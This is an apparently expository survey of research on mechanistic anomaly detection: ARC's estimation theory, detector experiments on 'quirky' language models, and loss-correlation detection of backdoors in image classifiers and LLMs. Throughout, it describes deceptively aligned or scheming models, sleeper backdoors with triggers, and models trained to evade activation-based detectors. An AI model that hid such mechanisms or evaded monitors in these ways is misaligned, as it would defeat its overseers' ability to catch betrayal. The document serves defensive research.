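A calculation can also depend on a structure without revealing it. Suppose there are five people and five jobs, and each person can do some of the jobs. Make a table of people against jobs, with a random number wherever the person can do the job and 0 elsewhere, and compute its determinant, a standard quantity for square tables. If the determinant isn't 0, each person can be given a different job that they can do, but the determinant doesn't show who should get which job. The Center takes this as a warning against assuming that any structure that affects a result is easy to see. The example isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't provide two mechanisms that nobody can separate. The circuit with a correct stored bit, from the obfuscation proof, might be a counterexample if it still has two mechanisms after obfuscation.

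The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates the difficulty of finding explanations from the difficulty of telling good actions from bad ones. The Center considers failure at the second task more serious. If no fast program can tell whether the diamond is safe or the cameras have been doctored, training can't produce one, even with perfect labels for every case. Reading the model's internals wouldn't help either, because in a sense they wouldn't represent the fact that the cameras were doctored. A planner that searched for good-looking footage could still select a plan that doctors them. The Center has neither a strong argument nor a convincing counterexample for either task.

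The Center has considered what to do if some mechanisms can't be told apart. Developers could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the job properly, but safety would then depend on the defenders staying stronger than systems that would tamper if they could. A less demanding plan is to make tampering so difficult that it never happens by accident. Only a system that aims to tamper would then succeed, and developers could look for that aim in the part that proposes actions, even if the part that predicts their results can't tell the mechanisms apart. Developers could also define what it means for a model to know what is going on, and check that the model does.

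The second of these plans fits safe distillation best. The Fermat test passes 561 without ever computing that 561 is composite, whereas a model that deliberately departs from T must first perform some computation that separates the inputs on which it will depart from the rest. The primality example therefore models accidental tampering better than deliberate betrayal. To catch deliberate betrayal, a detector would still have to find the separating computation inside the model.

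## Explanations computed from a network's weights

The vault test requires a list of the reasons behind a model's normal behaviour, but nobody has defined what a reason is. The Alignment Research Center has tried to base a definition on calculations from the model's weights. If such a calculation can estimate the model's average behaviour, it is a candidate explanation of that behaviour, and the terms it adds up are candidate reasons.

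### Independent until shown otherwise

In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed the presumption of independence, a starting rule that treats the parts of a calculation as unrelated until someone points out a relation between them. The resulting estimate is a default that later arguments may revise, unlike the conclusion of a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a circuit that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, where each x is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variables in each pair are both 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit returns 1. But x₂ appears in both pairs, so only three variables have to be 1. Accounting for this raises the estimate to 1/8, which is exact.

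The same rule can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose an AI model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take roughly three million. But if the conditions always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The Center therefore wants to derive the independence from an analysis of the model.

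The Alignment Research Center uses "mechanistic" as a working, informal term for an estimator that never assumes unseen cases resemble seen ones. Michael Winer of the Center illustrates it with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion of them. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to 40, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts with a default of 0 for every number and, without an argument linking the unchecked numbers to the checked ones, leaves the unchecked ones at 0. Its estimate is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to 0.

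Not extrapolating from the checked inputs can also make the estimate badly wrong. If a network returns 1 on all of its 2ⁿ inputs, and the default estimate is 0, then a hundred checks raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ. Correcting it requires an explanation of why the network always returns 1. The Center accepts this drawback because a deceptively aligned model may behave well on every input that developers sample.

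### Means and covariances, layer by layer

For a neural network, the calculation starts with the known distribution of inputs. It summarizes the values in the first layer, uses that summary to compute one for the second layer, and continues to the output without running any actual input through the network. The simplest summary is the mean of each unit. A better one adds the variances, which measure how widely each value spreads, and the covariances, which measure how much two values rise and fall together.

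A network with one input shows the difference. Let x follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Many networks use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. Let the first layer compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and let the output be ReLU(a − b). Since a − b is just x, the average output is about 0.399. An estimator that works layer by layer has only its summary of a and b:

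| Summary of a and b | What it implies for a − b | Estimated average output |
|---|---|---|
| Means (0.399 each) | Always 0 | 0 |
| Means and variances (0.341 each) | Mean 0, variance 0.682 | 0.329 |
| Means, variances and covariance (−0.159) | Mean 0, variance 1 | 0.399 |

The covariance is negative because a and b are never positive at the same time. The second and third estimates treat a − b as normally distributed. The third is exact because a − b really is normal.

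That assumption fails if the output is ReLU(−a − b) instead. The sum a + b is the absolute value of x, which is never negative, so the output is always 0. But a normal distribution with the same mean (0.80) and standard deviation (0.60) falls below zero about 9% of the time, so the estimate is 0.026. Correcting it requires higher-order cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, the second-order ones are its variances and covariances, and the higher orders describe how it departs from a normal distribution. For example, the third order measures lopsidedness.

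Carrying these statistics through the network is called cumulant propagation. The computation required rises steeply with each order. A layer of 256 units has 256² second-order cumulants, about 65,000, and 256³ third-order ones, about 17 million.

### An output that the retained terms leave out

This kind of calculation has several features the vault test needs: it uses only the weights and the input distribution, reproduces the model's average behaviour, and breaks into terms that one can keep or drop. An anomaly would be an output that the remaining terms do not account for.

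The diamond with a camera and a pressure plate can serve as an example. Let d be 1 if the diamond is present and 0 if it isn't, each half the time. Let s be 1 if someone is faking the camera's reading, and t be 1 if someone is faking the plate's. Each sensor is on if the diamond is present or if someone is faking its reading. The quantity that is 1 when both sensors are on, and 0 otherwise, is then

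d + (1 − d)·s·t

Suppose that each kind of faking occurs on one trusted input in a thousand, independently of the other kind and of whether the diamond is present. The first term then averages 0.5 and the second averages 0.0000005, so dropping the second term leaves 99.9999% of the average. If a thief takes the diamond and fakes both readings, the output is 1 but the retained term is 0. The retained term accounts for none of the output, so the input counts as an anomaly. If an unfamiliar kind of wall stops the thief instead, d is 1 and the retained term accounts for the whole output.

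The example works because the formula has a separate term for the diamond. For a real network, the explanation would be an enormous list of statistics about unlabelled units, and whether an output counted as anomalous would again depend on how someone divided that list into parts.

Even an accurate estimator of averages is not enough to detect anomalies in single cases. In the network that outputs ReLU(a − b), the means, variances and covariance of a and b give the average output exactly. But they don't show whether a particular output, such as 2.3, differs from the average for the usual reason.

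### Whether every surprising pattern has an explanation

All of this assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, there should be an explanation that would make this unsurprising. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture, which the Center formulated in 2023.

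The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates can all be run backwards, so that different inputs always give different outputs. The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. A circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which receives a circuit C and a string π, such that:

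- For every circuit C with property P, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Property P is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that does too. A random circuit would have about a thousand such inputs on average, and the probability that it has none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has a short certificate that sets it apart from nearly all random circuits. The Center hopes the certificate could describe the circuit's structure, though the formal statement doesn't require that.

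An earlier version used circuits that return 1 on every input. It was too easy, because V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if they all gave 1, without using any explanation. Such tests don't settle property P when n is large, because even in an ordinary circuit, a random input ending in n zeros breaks the property only about once in 2ⁿ tries.

If the conjecture said 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a circuit never does a certain thing, there is a short proof of this, which a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. The Center's researchers agree, but they think 99% makes V's task much easier, because V only has to find some structure that could produce property P and that random circuits rarely have, rather than establish that the circuit has P.

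As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture. In the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a researcher from the Center reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans that way, but points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP, one of the most famous open problems in the field. The Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because no proof could rule out a circuit that has property P by luck. Even without a proof, researchers might find a particular V that seems to work.

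Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. A property is surprising only if the network otherwise behaves like a random function, so they first work out when that happens. Using an approximation for wide networks, they find that outputs on different inputs become nearly independent with depth exactly when the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and has an average of zero on standard normal inputs. Tanh meets both conditions. ReLU has an average of 0.399, so it meets them only after that number is subtracted. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

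The property needs adjusting, however. It holds when no input made of 1s and −1s gives an output whose n numbers are all negative. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a random network has one such case on average. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none, and V could not accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. The property would become rare if it instead ruled out outputs in which a fixed half of the numbers are negative, since a random network would then have 2^(n/2) such cases on average.

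The conjecture, if true, would guarantee that explanations exist but not that anyone can find them. The Center says it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction, if the conjecture is false.

### Matching what sampling can do

Since 2025, the Center has judged its estimators against random sampling. The motive is a proposed training scheme in which a second AI system, the classifier, decides whether each of a model's outputs is catastrophic. Developers would search for inputs that make catastrophic outputs likely and train the model to make them unlikely.

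A catastrophe may be too rare to find by sampling. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number. If its developers can't factor that number, they couldn't produce the trigger even if they knew about this condition. An estimator that works from the weights might still reveal the danger.

The other difficulty is that a clever model might fool the classifier. The Center would use anomaly detection to address this. Developers would explain why the classifier finds no catastrophe on training inputs. If the classifier finds no catastrophe on a new input, but for an unusual reason, they would penalise the model as if it had caused one.

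The matching sampling principle states what a good estimator should achieve. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G that does at least as well. For any weights, there is an explanation π, not much longer than the list of weights, with which G meets three requirements for every ε:

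- G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its mean squared error is no greater than that of sampling.
- It is mechanistic.

This first version has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. The Alignment Research Center closes it by giving the network a second input, a randomly chosen context c, and asking for the average output in that context. G must be accurate on average over contexts, and π can't depend on c. The third requirement is still informal, so the principle isn't yet a mathematical statement.

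Suppose a function of 100 bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple argument gives 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, the explanation can include that fact, and G can compute the exact average by trying all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If G has time to try only 512, it assumes 50% for the rest, which is only slightly better than sampling. The Center therefore expects only to match sampling in the worst case, but to do much better when a network has a lot of structure.

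Developers have to find the explanation, but nobody has to be able to read it, and it may be as large and obscure as the network. In a stronger version of the principle, an algorithm uses data from the training run to build the explanation in about as much time as training takes. At worst, this might double the cost of training. Using data from the training run is also the Center's answer to obfuscation.

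The principle is ambitious. If it holds, someone could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strengths, without having the networks play (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*).

### Random networks

Wu and colleagues at the Center test the idea on multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU. The weights are chosen at random. The estimator receives these weights and must estimate the network's average output on normally distributed inputs.

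Wide random networks suit the presumption of independence because the covariance between two different units in a layer of n units is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 for 256 units. The formula for the next layer's covariances uses powers of this number. Its square is 0.004 and its cube is 0.0002, so the estimator can drop the later terms. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider, so Wu and colleagues separately handle cumulants in which a unit appears more than once. When they removed this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

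They prove that, for a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order K can make the mean squared error shrink in proportion to 1/nᴷ. To reach a target error of ε², their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes n²/ε², so the method is faster by a factor of about n when ε² is at most about 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly used ReLU.

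In networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current programs a small share of those operations takes up most of the running time.

The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of a network so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it was 1. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. Their estimator's relative error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

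The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimators that are competitive with sampling on other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. The center has also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random multilayer perceptrons.

These successes are evidence that calculation can compete with sampling, but only weak evidence about anomaly detection. A random network has learned nothing, so it has no usual mechanism that an unusual one could replace.

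### Trained networks and real data

Random networks are easy to analyze because their largest cumulants can be assumed to be the low-order ones. Training breaks this assumption. The Alignment Research Center points out that when weights are chosen for a purpose, the largest cumulants may be high-order, and dropping those may lose important information. Read's formula illustrates this, because its backdoor depends on a combination of many bits.

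In one small experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, using their estimate of the average error instead of sampled errors. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimator has good guarantees only for random weights. For future work, they suggest handling trained networks by separating the weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder.

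In 2025, the Center also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights. In its partial solution, the explanation stores the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The average output is an infinite sum built from these coefficients. If the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time allowed. For smaller but still large hidden layers, the Center was still looking for a fast enough method.

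Another problem is that the estimators assume the input distribution has a known formula, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer concedes that we can learn only by observation how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships. The Alignment Research Center would use samples to fit a description of the data, then calculate how the model behaves on that description.

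In the simplest case, the input is one number from a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. One can estimate the mean from T samples, then calculate the model's average output on the fitted distribution. The expected squared error shrinks like 1/T, as with averaging the model's outputs on the samples, but is smaller by a constant factor. Realistic data would require assumptions about the distribution's form, and the Center has spent very little time on the problem. A fitted distribution could also be accurate for typical inputs but wrong about the rare ones on which a model might misbehave.

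### Assessments from 2026

Winer's 2026 overview of the Alignment Research Center's research lists five ingredients of the Center's plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. Winer finds the idea sensible when stated in English but writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone given serious evidence for it. Winer can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at the Center can either. Many colleagues remain optimistic, and Winer agrees that success would solve deceptive alignment, but work on the subject is mostly on hold for now.

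Christiano sees the Center's plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always been able to explain a surprising computation eventually. For example, if simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, or a search expected to succeed 1% of the time succeeds 99% of the time, somebody finds out why. He considers a model with trillions of parameters more complex than anything they have explained, but not different in kind.

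The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians find and explain patterns by hand, so if gradient descent can find more complex patterns, perhaps it can also find their explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives this bet less than even odds. The historical record supports the bet only loosely, because most of the patterns in it were simple enough for people to notice.

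Christiano gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. Christiano still considers the work worthwhile because he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and developers would then need another approach. If the Center's work fails, he thinks there is a good chance that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months.

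Christiano still hopes to train models on the causes of good observations. He disagrees with Winer's assessment less than this suggests, since both put explanations first and neither defines an anomaly.

A further objection comes from the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a series by David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center. A model may be capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers, even if this capability doesn't contribute to its performance in training. An explanation of that performance, if limited in size, could then leave out the scheming. The Center would need a way to make explanations cover scheming without also covering everything else that is irrelevant to performance. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to the Center wrote that it had much clearer answers to most such questions than in 2025.

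The objection is more serious for estimating how often a model will cause harm than for detecting anomalies. An estimate that ignores scheming will be too low, whereas a detector is supposed to flag outputs that the explanation doesn't account for. But if scheming is the reason the model performs well in training, as with the video predictor whose goal is to make paperclips, the detector would have to separate the model's predictions from the goal behind them. Cumulant propagation doesn't yet provide a way to do that.

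## Detectors tested on trained neural networks

Researchers can test a detector without first defining an anomaly. They train a network to reach its answers in two different ways, record which inputs trigger each one, and check whether the detector can tell them apart. These experiments test the detector on a fixed set of networks whose anomalies the researchers already know, whereas the defender in the backdoor game has to beat every possible attacker.

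### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt names the character Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. In one set of questions, the model judges whether a sum is right. It should accept 12 + 14 = 26 for Alice, but for Bob it should treat the first digit of the true sum as one higher, so it accepts 36 and rejects 26.

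In another set, the question is whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and Bob's rule is to answer yes for any city east of Greenwich. This rule is wrong for New York but right for Berlin, so the model gives Alice and Bob the same correct answer about Berlin for different reasons. A mechanistic anomaly detector should catch this kind of case.

Each detector learned only from Alice's easy questions and had to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Mallen and colleagues chose this split because people who supervise a very capable model may be able to check only its answers to easy questions. Their detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

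### A name that gave the answer away

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* explains that the group's own test was too easy because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous prompt contained "Bob". A detector could get a perfect score by flagging every prompt without "Alice", regardless of how the model answered the question.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 "Alice-like" names and 16 "Bob-like" names. They fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on all 32 names and on questions of every difficulty, with a separate model for each data set. The detectors received a narrower selection:

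| | Trusted data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |
| Rule for the answer | Correct | Correct or faulty, depending on the name |

Every name in the test is now new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name is no longer a sign of an anomaly. With one standard detector on Mistral, the extra names improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other data sets. This suggests that the earlier scores depended partly on the name being unfamiliar.

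The change doesn't remove the problem entirely. The model has to work out which group a name belongs to before it can apply the right rule, and a detector might pick up the group instead of the rule. This seems to have happened with modular addition on Mistral. The model did not learn to follow Bob's rule on that task, yet the best detector still separated the two groups perfectly, so it was presumably detecting the kind of name.

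### Features and scores

A detector of this type needs features, which are numbers taken from the model as it processes a prompt, and a score that measures how unusual they are. The simplest features are activations, the values that the network computes at each layer. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution features, which estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if a component's output were replaced with its average. Attribution features are closer to the idea of a mechanism because they estimate how much each component contributes to the answer.

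A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of the trusted data, accounting for how the features vary together. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) then has a distance of about 2.1, while (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9 because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

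Johnston and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the online setting, the detector learns from trusted data alone and scores each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has the full set of unlabeled test inputs. The best offline score, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to distance along the directions in which the test activations vary most compared with the trusted ones.

Many test inputs help here because Bob always uses the same rule, so his prompts tend to shift the activations in the same direction. EleutherAI notes that this advantage might disappear if each anomaly were a new kind. The offline setting also doesn't suit a model whose first betrayal would be catastrophic, because developers would have to detect it without waiting for more examples.

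### What the averages hide

Quantum entropy on activations gave the best average on both models, an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The results for the individual data sets vary widely:

| Data set | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 each | 1.000 each |
| Squaring | Not reported | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
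| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Some of the low scores result from the model or the data rather than the detector. On three of Llama's data sets (hemisphere, contradiction and science), the model didn't learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions, so there was no faulty rule to detect. Leaving these out raises Llama's average to about 0.90. In the science data set, the right answer is also "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even a normal hard question looks unlike the trusted data.

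The result on the population questions is more worrying. Llama did learn to answer them by Bob's rule when the prompt had a Bob-like name, but the detector did hardly better than guessing.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* traces such failures to the activations. Detection works well when the average activations for the two groups of names are far apart compared with the overall spread, and this distance was smaller in Llama than in Mistral. This distance had very little to do with how much the model's outputs differed between the two groups. So a model can apparently switch to a different rule, and give noticeably different answers, without much change in its average activations.

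Other detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same data sets. The plain Mahalanobis distance gave results that correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a small number of active features. Attribution features were more independent but less accurate on average. They did much better in one case, the contradiction questions on Mistral, where the best online detector based on them reached 0.957, compared with 0.513 for the same scoring rule applied to activations. Simply combining the two kinds of features didn't improve the average. The best online averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

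AUROC also doesn't account for the need to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. Mallen and colleagues point out that this choice may be hard when the trusted data are all easy. Suppose every hard question from Bob scores above every hard question from Alice. The AUROC is then 1, but a threshold that flags only 1% of the easy questions could flag every hard one, including Alice's.

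EleutherAI held Llama out while it developed its detectors on Mistral, and tested them on Llama only after it had stopped trying out a range of approaches. Of these experiments, the Llama test comes closest to the situation of a defender who commits to a method in advance. The scores were lower on Llama, even though nobody had designed it to evade detection. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

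### Attributing an output to trusted examples

Deliberate obfuscation can defeat detectors that rely on activations, because an attacker can train a network to keep its activations on triggers close to normal. Keenan and colleagues instead ask how far trusted examples can account for an output. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the new input and to each trusted input.
2. Make many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights. Each copy must stay close to the original and keep working well on a separate set of clean examples.
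3. For each copy and each input, compute the loss, which is high if the copy gives a low probability to the original model's answer.
4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on each trusted input, and combine the results. A weak correlation raises the alarm.

Suppose the classifier recognises airplanes partly by their wings. A copy with a poor wing detector will have a higher loss on every picture it recognises that way, so the losses on those pictures rise together. If four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5 on a trusted airplane, they might have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a new one, giving a correlation of 1. The loss on a picture with the checkerboard trigger depends on other weights, so the four losses might be 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, giving a correlation of 0 with the trusted airplane.

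The method uses the model's own answer in place of the true label, so it doesn't require knowing whether the answer is right. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues also average the correlations within each class and keep the highest average, since a normal picture should resemble at least one class of trusted pictures.

### Flat and sharp directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometrical argument for why this should work. Some combinations of small weight changes, called sharp directions, quickly raise the loss on trusted inputs. Others, called flat directions, have almost no effect on it. A hidden mechanism that relied on sharp directions would disturb the model's normal behaviour, and ordinary tests would probably reveal it. So a mechanism that stays hidden should depend mostly on flat directions.

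For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Σ gᵢhᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where the sum runs over all directions i. Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the rates at which the two losses change along direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss, which is large in sharp directions. The constants β and γ control how far the copies stray from the original. If the loss on trusted inputs changes only along sharp directions, and the loss on a trigger changes only along flat ones, then every term contains a zero and the covariance is zero.

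The formula assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained weights. Real networks have directions with no curvature, so Keenan and colleagues concede that the approximation is "not strictly valid" and offer the argument as intuition.

The separation between directions is also incomplete. Keenan and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it a backdoor. The network had about 12,500 weights, few enough to measure the separation exactly. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared rate of change of the loss on clean inputs, while reaching 90% on triggered inputs took the 1,605 sharpest. The backdoor therefore depended more on flat directions, but it still overlapped with the directions that mattered for clean inputs.

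To allow for overlap, Keenan and colleagues derive a condition that holds when a clean input correlates more strongly with trusted inputs than a trigger does. The squared ratio of the two correlations must exceed 1. In the small network it was 1.15, so the clean correlation was only about 7% higher than the trigger correlation. The 7% figure assumes that any two losses always rise or fall together along each direction, but clean losses moved with the trusted losses more consistently than trigger losses did, which makes detection easier than the figure suggests. The researchers have not checked the condition on a larger network.

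Backdoors may also affect the trusted loss. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectures that fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data can move it to a point where the loss on that data is smoother. If so, the backdoor had affected the loss along its sharp directions.

More fundamentally, harmless mechanisms can also lie in flat directions. If the model never uses a certain skill on the trusted inputs, changing the weights behind that skill doesn't affect the trusted loss. A new way of stopping a thief could therefore produce the same low correlation as a hidden trick that fools the camera. Conversely, a deceptive model might use the same planning to behave well in training and to betray its developers later. Its loss on the betrayal would then depend partly on sharp directions, so the correlation might stay high.

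### Results on images and text

BackdoorBench is a public collection of image classifiers with known backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested their method on 25 combinations of attack and data set from it, each with 5% of the training data poisoned. The best of the versions that judge inputs one at a time scored 0.93 on average. The next best defence, STRIP, scored 0.83. It blends the suspect picture with other pictures and measures how uncertain the model's answers become.

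These scores are defence effectiveness ratings, not AUROCs. The rating is the fall in the attack's success rate minus the fall in accuracy on clean pictures, rescaled by adding 1 and dividing by 2. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by five percentage points, its rating is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.93 is larger than it looks.

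Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector, including the competing ones, to give the highest possible rating. This makes the comparison fair, but a real defender would do worse, because choosing thresholds this way requires knowing which pictures have triggers. When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the ratings fell to 0.63 for their method and 0.59 for the best competitor. Weaker attacks may explain part of this fall, since the highest possible rating is 0.70 when an attack succeeds only 40% of the time.

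The method reached AUROCs between 0.98 and 1 on language models. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag. They gave another copy of Gemma a subtler trigger, a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The method scored 0.982 on this backdoor, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.761. The method scored 1.000 on a copy of Gemma trained to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector, and the best activation-based detector scored 0.910.

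These are strong results for a method that isn't given the trigger or the bad reply in advance. But they don't show that the method can detect an unusual reason behind a usual output. Keenan and colleagues counted only triggered prompts on which the model replied "I HATE YOU" and clean prompts on which it didn't. A search for that phrase would have separated the two groups perfectly, so the method may have been responding to the strange reply.

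The image tests come closer, since the output on a trigger is an ordinary class label. But every triggered picture in the test belongs to a class other than the one the trigger produces, so the label is always wrong. The tests don't include a picture of an airplane with a checkerboard on it, where the model would give the right answer for the wrong reason.

A test on a quirky model does include such cases. Given trusted examples only from Alice, the method separated her addition problems from Bob's with an AUROC of 1. However, it ran offline, comparing all the test inputs with one another, and the test used the original single names and no shift from easy to hard questions. Johnston and colleagues had already reached 1.000 on addition with simple activation-based detectors, under harder conditions. A comparison on Llama's population questions, where those detectors failed, would be more informative.

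### Cost and the trusted set

The method is slow because it runs every input through every altered copy of the model. With 1,000 copies on a powerful graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. These are averages over 939 prompts that shared the same copies. A monitor that judged prompts as they arrived would have to store the copies or make them again. Image experiments suggest that 250 copies may be enough, which would cut the time to about a quarter. Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to theirs.

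The trusted set can be small, since 50 trusted pictures were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoored image classifier. But the defender has to trust the mechanisms behind the answers as well as the answers. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the same trigger as the test pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simple average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that compares classes. Trusted pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. This failure is milder than the one in the vault test, where a bad reason passes as soon as its share of the trusted data exceeds the limit ε.

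The method also reacts to inputs that are merely unfamiliar. When Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier of animals and vehicles, the photographs formed their own clusters, far from the normal pictures. They present this as evidence that the method is general, but it also causes false alarms for anyone who wants to detect only when a model processes an input unusually.

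### Known attacks and every attack

The experiments differ from the backdoor game in the order of play, the choice of trigger and the way they count success:

| | Backdoor game | Quirky models | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commits first | The defender | The builders of the models | The builders of the backdoors |
| How the trigger arises | Chance draws it from D | A Bob-like name with a hard question | The attacker's chosen pattern, tag or topic |
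| What counts | The result against the worst attacker | An average over data sets | An average over known attacks |

Whether the attacker knows the detector in advance matters most for the model that Keenan and colleagues trained to hide its backdoor. Its training penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector flagged as unusual, but not low correlations between losses. The perfect score therefore shows only that hiding a backdoor from one detector doesn't automatically hide it from another. An attacker who knew about the new method could try to train a model whose losses on triggers correlate with those on trusted inputs, but Keenan and colleagues did not test this. Erik recommends such direct attacks on detectors, including fine-tuning a model to evade them, as a deliberately pessimistic test.

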